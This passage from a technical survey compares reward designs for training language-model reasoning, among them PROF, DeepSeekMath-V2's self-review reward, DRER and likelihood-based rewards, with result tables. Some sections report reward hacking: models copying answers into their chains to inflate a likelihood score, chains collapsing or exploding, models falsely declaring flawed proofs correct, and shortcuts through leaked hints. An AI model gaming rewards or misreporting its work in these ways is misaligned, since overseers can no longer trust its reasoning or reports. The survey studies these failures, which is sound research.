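PROF, the filtering method in *Beyond Correctness*, uses step scores only to choose which responses the model learns from and leaves them out of the reward. The model generates more responses than the update needs, and PROF separates the correct ones from the incorrect ones. It keeps the correct responses with the highest average step scores, after marking down those with only one step or too many. It keeps either a random selection of the incorrect responses or those with the lowest scores. It keeps the numbers of correct and incorrect responses as close to equal as it can.

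Suppose five of eight responses are right and the update uses four. PROF keeps the two right answers with the best step scores and two wrong ones, and the advantages are +1 and −1 as usual. The three discarded right answers have no effect on the update. A gated reward, by contrast, can give a negative advantage to a right answer with poorly rated reasoning. If all eight responses are right, PROF produces no update, so noise in the step scores cannot cause one.

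The paper compares PROF with a run called Blend, which adds 0.8 times the average step score to a correctness reward of 1 or −1. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Correctness only | Blend | PROF, wrong answers chosen at random | PROF, wrong answers chosen by score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
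| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

Blend satisfies the rule for safe weights, since the step scores can change the reward by at most 0.8 and the correctness reward differs by 2 between right and wrong answers. It still did worse than rewarding correctness alone on every model, because ranking right answers above wrong ones does not stop a model from padding its right answers.

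PROF's filter is only moderately good at finding bad reasoning. Claude, Anthropic's language model, flagged flawed reasoning in 26% of the correct responses from the untrained 7-billion-parameter model. Discarding the half with the lowest step scores removed 66% of the flagged responses, while discarding half at random would have removed about 50%.

Claude found flaws in 8% of correct test responses from the model trained on correctness alone and in 6% of those from the model trained with PROF. The rate was 26% before training, which suggests that the outcome reward alone removed most of the flawed reasoning, although the untrained model's responses came from a different sample. PROF uses extra computation to write and score the responses it discards, but it still outperformed correctness-only training on the 7-billion-parameter model when both methods had the same computing budget.

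### A reward for admitting that a proof fails

DeepSeek had listed step scores among its failed attempts when it trained R1, but in November 2025 it published a combined reward for mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) needed one for *DeepSeekMath-V2* because a proof has no final answer for a program to check. They trained a verifier to give each proof a score s of 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed.

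The model writes a proof, then reviews it and predicts its score, s′. The reward is

R = f · [0.76s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m]

Here f is 1 if the response has the right format and 0 if not. A further check produces m, a number from 0 to 1 that measures whether the problems named in the review exist and justify the predicted score. The table gives the reward when f and m are both 1.

| Verifier's score | Model predicts 1 | Model predicts 0.5 | Model predicts 0 |
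| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The model is rewarded for accurately reviewing its own proof even when the proof is wrong. A model that writes a failed proof and says so earns 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect earns nothing. If the review counted only when the proof was correct, both would earn zero. Shao and colleagues wanted this difference because their model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The weights ensure that a better proof always earns more, whatever its review: a flawed proof earns at most 0.24, a nearly sound one between 0.38 and 0.62, and a rigorous one at least 0.76. If every proof in a group fails, GRPO's normalization magnifies the small difference between honest and false reviews, so the model can still learn to recognise its failures.

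The verifier's own reward multiplies three terms: whether its format is valid, how close its score is to a human expert's, and the quality of its analysis. Without the last term, it could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while citing flaws that don't exist. Adding the term raised the average quality of its analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate. The same model supplied both the reward and the quality ratings, so some of the increase may come from the verifier learning what that model rates highly.

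DeepSeek's researchers kept retraining the verifier on new proofs as the model improved, although DeepSeek had earlier objected to the resources needed to retrain learned scorers. In the last two rounds, automatic labels based on many repeated checks replaced human labels.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. To get these results, it started with 64 proofs of each problem, checked each one 64 times, and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. The published experiments do not include a run without the reward for self-review, so they do not show how much of the performance came from that reward rather than from the verifier or the search.

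## Paying for reasoning that raises the likelihood of the right answer

A language model assigns a probability to any text that could come next, including an answer it would not have written. A designer who knows the right answer can therefore score a chain of thought by how much more likely it makes that answer. This score requires no judge, trained step scorer or extra completions. In *Rethinking Reasoning Quality in Large Language Models through Enhanced Chain-of-Thought via RL*, He, Rong and colleagues (2025) added such a score to a correctness reward and named the result Dynamic Reasoning Efficiency Reward (DRER).

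### The likelihood gain

After each rollout, DRER keeps the chain of thought, swaps the model's own answer for the right one, and computes the log-probability of each token in the right answer. If the answer has T tokens, the average is

ℓ_with = (1/T) Σ_t log π(a*_t | question, chain, earlier answer tokens)

where π is the probability under the model in training and a*_t is token t of the right answer. The same calculation, with a prompt that asks for the answer directly, gives ℓ_without. The likelihood gain is

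Δ = ℓ_with − ℓ_without

The logarithms are natural, so the gain is in nats, and a gain of one nat means the probability rose by a factor of about 2.7. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.1 without reasoning and 0.8 with it, the gain is log 8, or about 2.1 nats.

DRER then applies the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, a curve that is steepest at zero and levels off at −1 and 1. The full reward is

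R = task reward + w · tanh(Δ)

He and colleagues set w to 1. Their task reward gives 1 for the correct format and −1 for an incorrect one. It then adds 2 for a right answer, −1.5 for a wrong one, or −2 if a program cannot find an answer.

Tanh has a range of width 2, and the gap in reward between right and wrong answers is 3.5, so the rule for safe weights allows any weight below 1.75. At w = 1, a well-formatted right answer gets a reward of at least 2, and a well-formatted wrong answer gets at most 0.5. The rule does not cover right answers in the wrong format. Such an answer with the worst reasoning score would get 0, which is less than the 0.5 for a well-formatted wrong answer with the best reasoning score.

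DRER has no gate, so wrong answers receive reasoning scores too. This is less risky than with a judge, because DRER's score is based on the likelihood of the right answer. The score can also provide partial credit. Harder problems in He and colleagues' data require several true-or-false verdicts, and the answer part of the task reward is −1.5 whether one verdict is wrong or all are. The gain is higher for a chain that makes most of the correct verdicts likely than for one that makes none of them likely.

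### When the comparison without reasoning matters

The chain of thought does not enter ℓ_without, so this term is the same for every rollout of a question. Without the tanh, the reward for rollout i would be

R_i = task reward_i + w · ℓ_with,i − w · ℓ_without

and GRPO's subtraction of the group mean would remove the last term. Subtracting the likelihood without reasoning would have no effect on training. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, make a related point about measures that replace the chain with filler or with unrelated reasoning. The comparison text does not depend on what the model wrote, so they expect such measures to give little or noisy information about the reasoning within a GRPO group.

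Because of the tanh, ℓ_without affects how much the rewards for a question's rollouts differ. Suppose two chains give the right answer average log-probabilities of −0.1 and −1.1. If ℓ_without is −1.1, the gains are 1 and 0, and the rewards differ by 0.76. If ℓ_without is −3.1, the gains are 3 and 2, and the rewards differ by 0.03. DRER therefore distinguishes poorly between helpful chains on questions where reasoning greatly raises the likelihood of the right answer.

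Dividing the gain by a temperature before taking the tanh would spread these scores out. With a temperature of 3, the rewards for gains of 2 and 3 would differ by 0.18, and those for gains of 0 and 1 by 0.32. He and colleagues don't use a temperature, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

*RLPR* (2025), published three months before DRER, also subtracts the right answer's probability without reasoning from its probability with reasoning. It averages the token probabilities instead of their logarithms, because a product of probabilities was too sensitive to small differences such as synonyms. It then clips the difference to between 0 and 1, so all chains that make the right answer less likely score 0, whereas DRER still distinguishes slightly harmful chains from very harmful ones. *RLP* (2025) uses the plain log-likelihood difference during pretraining, where the model writes a thought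 before predicting the next token of ordinary text.

If every answer in a group is right, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo the flattening, just as it cancels the weight. The main run by He and colleagues should avoid this because it uses DAPO, which they describe as requiring both right and wrong answers in each group.

### The length factor and its temperature

DRER also adjusts each rollout for length, after computing its advantage. At every validation round, it records the lengths of correct, well-formatted responses at each difficulty level. The 5th and 95th percentiles of those lengths become the limits for the next stretch of training. A response outside the limits has its advantage multiplied by

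g = exp(−excess / τ)

where the excess is the distance to the nearer limit, and τ is a temperature. He and colleagues recommend a τ between 5 and 10 and use 8. The table shows how much of its advantage a response keeps.

| Tokens outside the limits | τ = 5 | τ = 8 | τ = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 37% | 54% | 61% |
| 10 | 14% | 29% | 37% |
| 20 | 1.8% | 8.2% | 14% |
| 50 | 0.005% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

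Responses in these experiments could be up to 4,096 tokens long, so an excess of 50 tokens is small. The factor is close to a hard cutoff at any of these temperatures. Setting the limits also requires correct responses, but the untrained model solved almost none of the hardest problems.

Since the factor is always positive, it can shrink an advantage but never change its sign. It also shrinks negative advantages, so a long wrong answer is penalized less than one of normal length. The next table shows the calculation for a group of four well-formatted rollouts with w = 1 and τ = 8.

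| Rollout | Answer | Gain | Reward | Advantage | Tokens over the limit | Final advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Right | 2 | 3.96 | +0.98 | 0 | +0.98 |
| B | Right | 3 | 4.00 | +1.00 | 5 | +0.53 |
| C | Wrong | 0 | −0.50 | −1.18 | 50 | −0.002 |
| D | Wrong | 1 | 0.26 | −0.81 | 0 | −0.81 |

C scores worst on answer, reasoning and length, yet the update barely lowers its probability. B loses almost half its advantage because of five extra tokens, far more than it had gained over A through better reasoning.

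*DRPO* (2025) warns that group-relative advantages can mislead training once the reward includes length, because the reward for a long correct answer may fall below the group's mean. It treats right and wrong answers separately, so a length penalty can reduce the positive signal for a right answer but never make it negative. DRER also never lets length turn a positive advantage negative, but it gives up most of the signal from long wrong answers, so it does little directly to stop a model from rambling on problems it cannot solve. Any shortening has to come from reinforcing correct responses within the length limits.

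### Results on LogicTree

He and colleagues built a dataset, LogicTree, for training and testing. A program nests seven standard rules of deduction to a depth of one to eight and fills the slots with unrelated everyday statements, such as ones about ducks' eggs or hydrangeas. Because the statements are unrelated, world knowledge doesn't help and the model has to reason from the premises it is given. Each logical structure appears in five versions with different statements. The dataset has 9,600 questions, about 800 of them for testing.

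They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for 400 steps with 16 rollouts per question. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column is the share of logical structures for which the model answered all five versions correctly.

| Model | Depth 1 | Depth 4 | Depth 7 | Depth 8 | Average, all depths | All five versions right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
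| Before training | 36 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 13 | 1 |
| DAPO with DRER | 90 | 59 | 31 | 31 | 60 | 41 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 96 | 71 | 25 | 7 | 53 | 32 |

If the test questions are spread evenly, each depth has about 100, and the 31% at depth 8 has a standard error of nearly 5 points. The gain over the untrained model is still far too large to be due to chance. The comparison with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger open model, is less informative because only the small model had trained on LogicTree. Models could also reply "Unknown", which counts against accuracy, and He and colleagues think this lowered the score of OpenAI's o4-mini.

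Most of the rise from 13% to 60% may have come from ordinary reinforcement learning, and He and colleagues show only training curves for the comparison with GRPO and DAPO without DRER. They write that both methods achieved similar or higher accuracy with DRER and reached the baseline's final accuracy sooner. They also report 75% fewer tokens than the baselines.

No ablation separates the reasoning score from the length factor, so the length factor alone might have saved as many tokens with the same accuracy, and the reasoning score alone might have done better than the two together. *PACR* (2025) provides better controlled evidence for a related score, which rewards increases in the model's confidence in the right answer over the course of the chain. It reports higher accuracy than Dr. GRPO with an outcome reward at every model size tested, and a larger gain from rewarding individual steps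 than from giving each response one score.

The DRER-trained model improved on four other benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 12.8% to 16.5% on AIME 2024 and from 71.7% to 73.3% on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge. It also rose by 2.5 points on ZebraLogic and 4.0 points on ProntoQA, two sets of logic puzzles. These comparisons are all with the untrained model, so plain DAPO might have produced the same gains.

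### Does the gain measure confidence?

In their abstract, He and colleagues report that training raised the model's confidence in its answers by an average of 30%, but in their introduction they give the average as roughly 60%. They don't explain in either place how they calculated the figure, so the size of the effect is unclear.

Before training, they checked the likelihood gain on 500 LogicTree problems and 500 from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic. They had the model answer each problem with and without reasoning, and grouped the results by which answers were right. The table shows the average gain in nats.

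| Answer without reasoning | Answer with reasoning | GSM8K | LogicTree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | +2.46 | +1.81 |
| Right | Right | −0.47 | −4.76 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −4.32 | −1.13 |
| Right | Wrong | −5.00 | −3.79 |

When reasoning turned a wrong answer into a right one, the typical probability of a token in the right answer rose about twelvefold on GSM8K and sixfold on LogicTree. This is a basic check on the measure, since a model that switches to the right answer should also assign it a higher probability.

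The second row is harder to explain. He and colleagues describe these as "marginal gains", but both figures are losses, and the one for LogicTree is larger than the loss when reasoning led the model to a wrong answer. It is also implausible. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so a gain of −4.76 means that the right answer's tokens had a typical probability below 1% after the reasoning, even though the model had just produced that answer. The entry may be a mistake, or the reference answer may have been laid out differently from the model's, which would lower its likelihood regardless of the reasoning. If the same mismatch affected training, tanh would have pushed the scores of many good chains close to −1, leaving almost no difference between them.

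The average reasoning score rose sharply during training, which He and colleagues take as proof that the chains had become more useful. But the score is based on the difference between ℓ_with and ℓ_without, so it also rises if the model gets worse at answering without reasoning. That could easily happen, because every rollout in training includes a chain of thought. Separate curves for ℓ_with and ℓ_without would show whether it did.

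### Deriving the answer or only stating it

The likelihood gain depends on the probability of the right answer after the full chain, and a chain can raise that probability just by stating the answer. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.05 without reasoning. One chain derives it step by step and raises the probability to 0.95, for a score of 0.994. Another guesses it in the first line, repeats it several times and raises the probability to 0.99, so DRER gives it a slightly higher score of 0.995.

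The model does not see the right answer during training, which limits how much it can gain by guessing an answer and repeating it. If the guess is wrong, repeating it makes the right answer less likely and the score falls toward −1. In this example, guessing therefore raises the score on average only if the model is right more than half the time. That can happen when a hint or a pattern in the data reveals the answer, or when the model can work out the answer before writing anything. In such cases, the written reasoning may be a justification added afterwards.

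He and colleagues acknowledge that nobody rated the quality of the chains. Their one sample response to a LogicTree problem has six steps, such as "Identify the conditions and implications in each statement." None of the steps mentions a premise or draws a conclusion, but both verdicts that follow are correct. They do not say which model wrote the response. If the trained model wrote it, that model had learned to answer correctly without writing out a deduction, at least on this problem.

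How early the right answer becomes likely can help separate derivations from shortcuts. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the right answer's likelihood after every step of a chain, whereas DRER measures it only at the end. They compared ordinary solutions with ones that depended on a shortcut, such as a prompt that attributes the answer to a Stanford professor. In the shortcut solutions, the answer tended to be likely from the start. They calculated the area under each chain's likelihood curve and how often a random shortcut solution had a larger area than a random ordinary one (50% by chance).

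On mathematics problems, the result was 75% with the professor's hint and 95% for a model that had learned to read the answer from the question's index number. It was 10% for a model trained with a faulty checker that accepted any multiple of five. That shortcut leads to wrong answers, so the right answer never became likely. DRER's score would also be low here, so DRER offers some protection against a faulty checker but none against leaked answers.

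*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains one model to rewrite questions so that another can solve them. It penalizes the rewriting model for leaking the answer if a rewritten question makes the right answer much easier to predict. This is compatible with rewarding a chain of thought for the same effect, because a chain of thought is supposed to do the reasoning that a clearer question should leave to the solver. But since a rise in the answer's predictability can indicate either success or leakage, it cannot by itself identify good reasoning.

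Chains that state the answer early can also make poor training material. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models trained on solutions written with the answer in view to models trained on solutions written without it. The first group did worse on new problems and wrote longer responses. In one comparison, the first group gave the right answer within the first fifth of their reasoning 48.7% of the time, against 36.5% for the second. These models learned by imitation, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

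### A later test for copied answers

The closest test in reinforcement learning uses a related reward. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward a chain for making the model's own answer likely, whether or not that answer is right. In place of a prompt without reasoning, they compare it with the chains from the other rollouts in the group:

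I_i = log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log [(1/G) Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k)]

Here x is the question, o_i is the answer in rollout i, z_i is that rollout's reasoning chain, and G is the number of rollouts. The result is multiplied by a constant and capped, so very large gains add no extra reward.

The researchers tested whether a model would copy its answer into its reasoning to raise this score. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, for 500 steps on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. In some runs, the prompts revealed how the grading worked.

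| Reward | Information in the prompt | Accuracy (%) | Average copies of the answer | Chains with two or more copies (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood-based | None | 81.6 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| Likelihood-based | Predictable answers earn more | 91.3 | 2.46 | 55.1 |
| Likelihood-based | The formula and how to exploit it | 90.0 | 1.06 | 26.0 |
| Task reward only | None | 91.4 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
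| Task reward only | The formula and how to exploit it | 89.8 | 0.33 | 2.0 |

Anwar and colleagues conclude that gaming was rare. A judge model found deliberate attempts in at most 1.1% of responses, and they consider the differences in the average likelihood score too small to matter. But copying was common when the prompt mentioned the grading. With the formula in the prompt, 26.0% of chains contained repeated copies under the likelihood-based reward but only 2.0% under the task reward, so the prompt alone does not explain the copying. The likelihood score was also 26% higher when the prompt said that predictable answers earn more. Copying was uncommon in the runs without such information, which are the closest match to DRER because its prompts do not describe its reward. In those runs, accuracy was ten points lower under the likelihood-based reward, but the gap disappears in the other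 runs and may be due to chance.

Anwar and colleagues argue that their comparison with other rollouts removes the incentive to copy, because an answer that every chain predicts gets no reward. This does more to keep copying from raising the average score than to keep it from influencing the update. If two rollouts in a group give the same answer in the same words, the subtracted term is the same for both and cancels when their rewards are compared, as DRER's does without the tanh. Below the cap, the chain that makes the answer likelier still gets a higher reward, even if it does so by repeating the answer.

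## Using the likelihood of the reference answer as the reward

DRER adds a likelihood score to a correctness reward. A designer can instead reward the model only for how likely the reference answer, the one in the training data, becomes after the reasoning. This reward doesn't require checking the model's own answer, so it also works for proofs and essays that no program can grade. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared five such rewards on short and long answers in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. On long answers, the rewards that worked almost eliminated the reasoning.

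### From correctness to probability

Suppose that after a chain of thought z, the model has a 0.6 chance of writing the reference answer a*. An outcome reward samples one answer and pays 1 if it matches, so this chain earns 0.6 on average. In general,

average of [1 if a = a*, otherwise 0] = π(a* | question, z)

where the average runs over the answers a that the model might write after z. The probability reward pays the right-hand side directly. It equals the correctness reward in expectation but removes the luck of sampling an answer. For this chain, the outcome reward has a standard deviation of 0.49, while the probability reward is always 0.6.

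Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this method VeriFree in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* and prove that its updates vary no more than updates based on sampled answers. They compared it with training on the verdicts of a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier model. When they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model, VeriFree scored 46.9% on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, and training with the verifier scored 47.0%. The scores were 63.5% and 63.0% at 4 billion parameters, and 67.2% and 65.9% at 8 billion.

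The equality holds only if a single string counts as correct. If 8/5 and 1.6 are both right and the model is equally likely to write either, a reasoning chain that fully determines the value still gets a reward of only 0.5. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes VeriFree as trading the false positives of a verifier model for the false negatives of exact matching. Zhou and colleagues trained only on answers of fewer than seven tokens, which limits the number of ways to write each one. In a separate test on mathematics, adding equivalent answers improved accuracy slightly.

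### Why probability fails on long answers

Let p_1 to p_T be the probabilities that the model gives to the T tokens of the reference answer, each conditioned on the question, the chain and the earlier answer tokens. The five rewards combine these probabilities as follows.

| Reward | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Probability | P = p_1 · p_2 · … · p_T |
| Average probability | (p_1 + … + p_T) / T |
| Log-probability | log P = log p_1 + … + log p_T |
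| Average log-probability | (log P) / T |
| JEPO | log of the average of P over the chains in a group |

The next table shows two example chains for a 3-token answer and two for a 200-token proof. For simplicity, all answer tokens in a column have the same probability, shown at the top.

| Reward | 3 tokens, 0.9 each | 3 tokens, 0.6 each | 200 tokens, 0.30 each | 200 tokens, 0.28 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
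| Probability | 0.73 | 0.22 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹¹ |
| Average probability | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Log-probability | −0.32 | −1.53 | −240.8 | −254.6 |
| Average log-probability | −0.11 | −0.51 | −1.20 | −1.27 |

The better chain makes the proof about a million times as likely, but both probabilities are so close to zero that the update has practically no effect. The log-probabilities differ by 13.8, so they still rank the chains. These values are realistic, since an untrained Llama model in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' tests gave the tokens of reference proofs a typical probability of 0.28. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would not fix the probability reward, because the tiny constant added to the denominator is far larger than either probability.

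*RLPR* avoids the problem by averaging the token probabilities. If one token's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.05 while the answer's other two tokens stay at 0.7 and 0.9, the product becomes five times as large, but the average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. Replacing the average with the product lowered accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of university-level science questions, from 55.4% to 33.5%.

*RLPR* subtracts the answer's probability without reasoning from the reward. Removing this subtraction lowered accuracy on the same test by 2.7 points. As with DRER, the subtraction would cancel within a group if the method did not also set negative results to zero. In one test on mathematics problems, combining the probability reward with a correctness check raised accuracy from 44.8% to 48.8% on TheoremQA but lowered it from 50.0% to 49.0% on Minerva, another science and mathematics benchmark.

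*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces JEPO. The model's overall chance of giving the reference answer is the average of P over its possible chains, so JEPO averages P before taking the logarithm. A chain's credit is the logarithm of the group's average P minus the logarithm of the average without that chain. If four chains have P values of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first gets +1.10 and each of the others gets −0.20. Comparing each chain's log-probability with the average of the others would give +2.20 and −0.73. JEPO therefore penalizes weak chains relatively lightly when another chain in the group has found the answer.

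All five rewards depend on the model's own probabilities, so the full update has two parts. The first makes helpful chains more likely, and the second makes the reference answer more likely after the chain the model wrote. The second part is much like supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate reference answers. It is proportional to P under the probability reward, so it almost vanishes after a bad chain, but it always has full weight under the log-probability reward. Zhou and colleagues object that if a chain concludes that 7 apples remain and the reference answer is 6, the update still trains the model to write 6 after that chain. Tang and colleagues found that a weight of 0.01 or less on the second part worked well for short answers, while long answers needed a weight of about 1.

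### Accuracy on short answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5, with 3 billion parameters each. They used about 7,000 problems from MATH and 39,000 from DeepScaleR, another mathematics dataset, with 32 chains per question. The table gives accuracy in percent, first with greedy decoding and then with random sampling at temperature 1. Each result is the average of two runs.

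| Model and data | Untrained | Outcome reward | Probability | Average probability | Log-probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, MATH | 17.1 / 10.8 | 42.7 / 41.4 | 44.2 / 41.4 | 44.0 / 38.4 | 43.3 / 34.7 |
| Qwen, MATH | 21.2 / 16.6 | 55.9 / 55.4 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 57.4 / 47.3 | 56.8 / 44.2 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 10.1 / 5.2 | 28.6 / 28.5 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 30.8 / 21.7 | 32.4 / 18.0 |
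| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 14.0 / 11.0 | 38.3 / 38.6 | 38.7 / 36.8 | 39.2 / 28.8 | 37.9 / 25.8 |

Answers had to match the reference exactly, so some of the improvement over the untrained models probably comes from learning how the references are written. With greedy decoding, the log-probability reward beat the outcome reward by 1.3 points on average, mostly because of Llama's results on DeepScaleR. It did slightly worse than the outcome reward for Qwen on DeepScaleR, although Kwiatkowski and colleagues write that all the likelihood rewards did better. The advantage disappeared with four chains per question instead of 32, when the outcome, probability and log-probability rewards averaged 39.8%, 39.9% and 39.4%.

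With random sampling, models trained with the log-probability reward scored about ten points lower than those trained with the outcome reward. A likely reason is that the log-probability reward encourages a model to spread probability across answers. Suppose that, after a chain of thought, there is a 60% chance that the answer is X and a 40% chance that it is Y. The probability reward is highest on average if the model always answers X, while the log-probability reward is highest on average if the model gives X a probability of 0.6 and Y 0.4. Greedy decoding picks X in both cases and is right 60% of the time, but sampling from the second model gives the right answer only 52% of the time.

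The same tendency lowers perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 2 means the tokens of the reference answer had a typical probability of one half. Across the four combinations of model and data, perplexity was 1.6 to 2.3 with the log-probability reward, 5.9 to 15.3 with the probability reward and 8.3 to 34.9 with the outcome reward. Supervised fine-tuning without reasoning gave 2.0 to 2.7 and was worse than the log-probability reward in all four, which is evidence that the written reasoning helped predict short answers.

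Kwiatkowski and colleagues consider JEPO's extra complexity unjustified because its greedy accuracy was close to that of the plain log-probability reward. With random sampling, however, JEPO was 4.6 points better on average. They ran this comparison with only four chains per question.

### How the reasoning disappeared on long answers

For long answers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues used about 50,000 general instructions from Alpaca and 50,000 proofs from NuminaMath. They measured how well each model predicted the reference answers but did not grade the answers it wrote. The table gives perplexity, then the average chain length in tokens.

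| Model and data | Untrained | Probability | Average probability | Log-probability | JEPO | Supervised fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, proofs | 3.62 / 474 | 3.62 / 470 | 3.05 / 9 | 3.04 / 9 | 3.04 / 34 | 3.04 / 5 |
| Qwen, proofs | 3.27 / 226 | 3.27 / 225 | 2.78 / 10 | 2.77 / 5 | 2.78 / 14 | 2.77 / 5 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 3.85 / 134 | 4.84 / 59 | 2.59 / 9 | 2.56 / 14 | 2.57 / 15 | 2.56 / 5 |
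| Qwen, Alpaca | 4.04 / 84 | 3.66 / 17 | 2.46 / 15 | 2.44 / 17 | 2.45 / 17 | 2.44 / 5 |

The lengths include formatting, which accounts for all five tokens under supervised fine-tuning. On proofs, the models learned almost nothing from the probability reward, as expected from the arithmetic. The other rewards improved perplexity but shortened the chains to between 5 and 34 tokens. With so little reasoning left, training with these rewards amounts to supervised fine-tuning and gives almost the same perplexity.

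On the mathematics problems with short answers, the log-probability reward also shortened chains early in training, but their length later recovered. Qwen's chains on MATH were 222 tokens long before training and 381 at the end. The probability and outcome rewards did not shorten chains early in training on these problems.

To find out what started the shortening, Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled 1,000 chains for each of 100 problems from the untrained Llama model. Within a problem, longer chains tended to make the reference answer less likely, both on MATH and on proofs. The correlation between length and log-probability was slightly positive when they pooled the chains for all the proofs, but training compares only chains for the same question. On MATH, replacing log-probability with probability made the average correlation within problems slightly positive, which fits the finding that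 chain length did not dip under that reward.

They then tried to preserve the reasoning in two ways. One was a stronger KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from its original behaviour. The other was an extra reward for length,

R_length = r · min(length − L, 0)

which subtracts r for every token by which a chain falls short of a threshold L, between 100 and 500 tokens. They set r to cancel what the model had gained by shortening its chains in the first 40 steps. If the reward had risen by 20 while the chains lost 400 tokens, for example, r would be 0.05, and a 100-token chain would lose 10 points with a threshold of 300. Both methods kept the chains longer, but the reference answers became less likely.

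The untrained model also predicted reference answers better directly after the question than after its own chain of thought. Kwiatkowski and colleagues therefore first trained it to predict the answers after chains it had already written, without training it on the chains. After reinforcement learning from this starting point, its chains were about 100 to 200 tokens long, but its perplexity still only matched that of supervised fine-tuning. The model's unfamiliarity with answering after a chain explains part of the shortening, but not why longer chains didn't help.

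Kwiatkowski and colleagues offer two further explanations. The first is that long chains may take longer to learn from, because it is harder to tell which of many tokens helped. Short chains would then do better early in training, and long ones would catch up later. This fits the dip and recovery on short answers, but it does not explain why the probability reward caused no dip, and it suggests that the length reward should have helped. The second is that a model may be able to reason internally as it writes a long answer, whereas a short answer has too few tokens for that. They suggest testing this with answers of intermediate length.

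The result may also depend on the amount of training. Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on NuminaMath proofs, and the models trained with JEPO predicted the reference proofs better than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, those runs were about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Tang and colleagues suggest that a chain written before a proof is usually only an outline, so most of the reasoning is in the proof itself. *Native Reasoning Models* (Wang et al., 2026) also reports clear gains over supervised fine-tuning on data without checkable answers, using Llama and Mistral models.

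### Ranking chains instead of scoring them

*NOVER* (2025) ranks the reasoning chains in a group by the perplexity of the reference answer and bases the reward on the rank, so even tiny differences on long answers affect the reward. Test scores were based on the answers the models wrote, with a judge model grading answers to open-ended questions. Across seven tasks that included story writing and translation, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 47.3%, compared with 38.9% after supervised fine-tuning. Grading written answers might therefore reveal benefits of reasoning that the likelihood of a reference answer does not show.

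The method adjusts perplexity for the length of the reasoning. With ℓ for the average loss per answer token and n for the number of reasoning tokens, the score is

exp(ℓ / (1 + log n))

and lower is better. The adjustment favours long chains. If ℓ is 1.2, a 50-token chain scores 1.28 and a 500-token chain scores 1.18, although both make the answer equally likely. The longer chain would still rank first if its loss were 1.7.

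This may have contributed to one of two kinds of reward hacking in early runs. In "reasoning explosion", the model wrote overlong, garbled text. In "reasoning collapse", it wrote almost nothing, for example just a keyword naming the subject of the problem. The developers added a reward for reasoning chains that beat others on both perplexity and length, and gave no reasoning reward to badly formatted responses. They also measured perplexity with a copy of the model updated only every 100 steps. Training was stable with all these changes.

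### A temperature on the loss

Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, turns a loss into a reward with the formula

exp(−ℓ/τ)

where ℓ is the average loss per token and τ is a temperature. Applied to a reference answer, this formula links several of the rewards above. At τ = 1/T, it gives the full probability P. At τ = 1, it gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is P^(1/T). At a large τ, it is close to 1 − ℓ/τ, a linear function of the average log-probability.

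| Loss per token (nats) | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1 | τ = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.905 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.368 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.000000002 | 0.135 | 0.980 |
| 4 | 0 (to 17 decimal places) | 0.018 | 0.961 |

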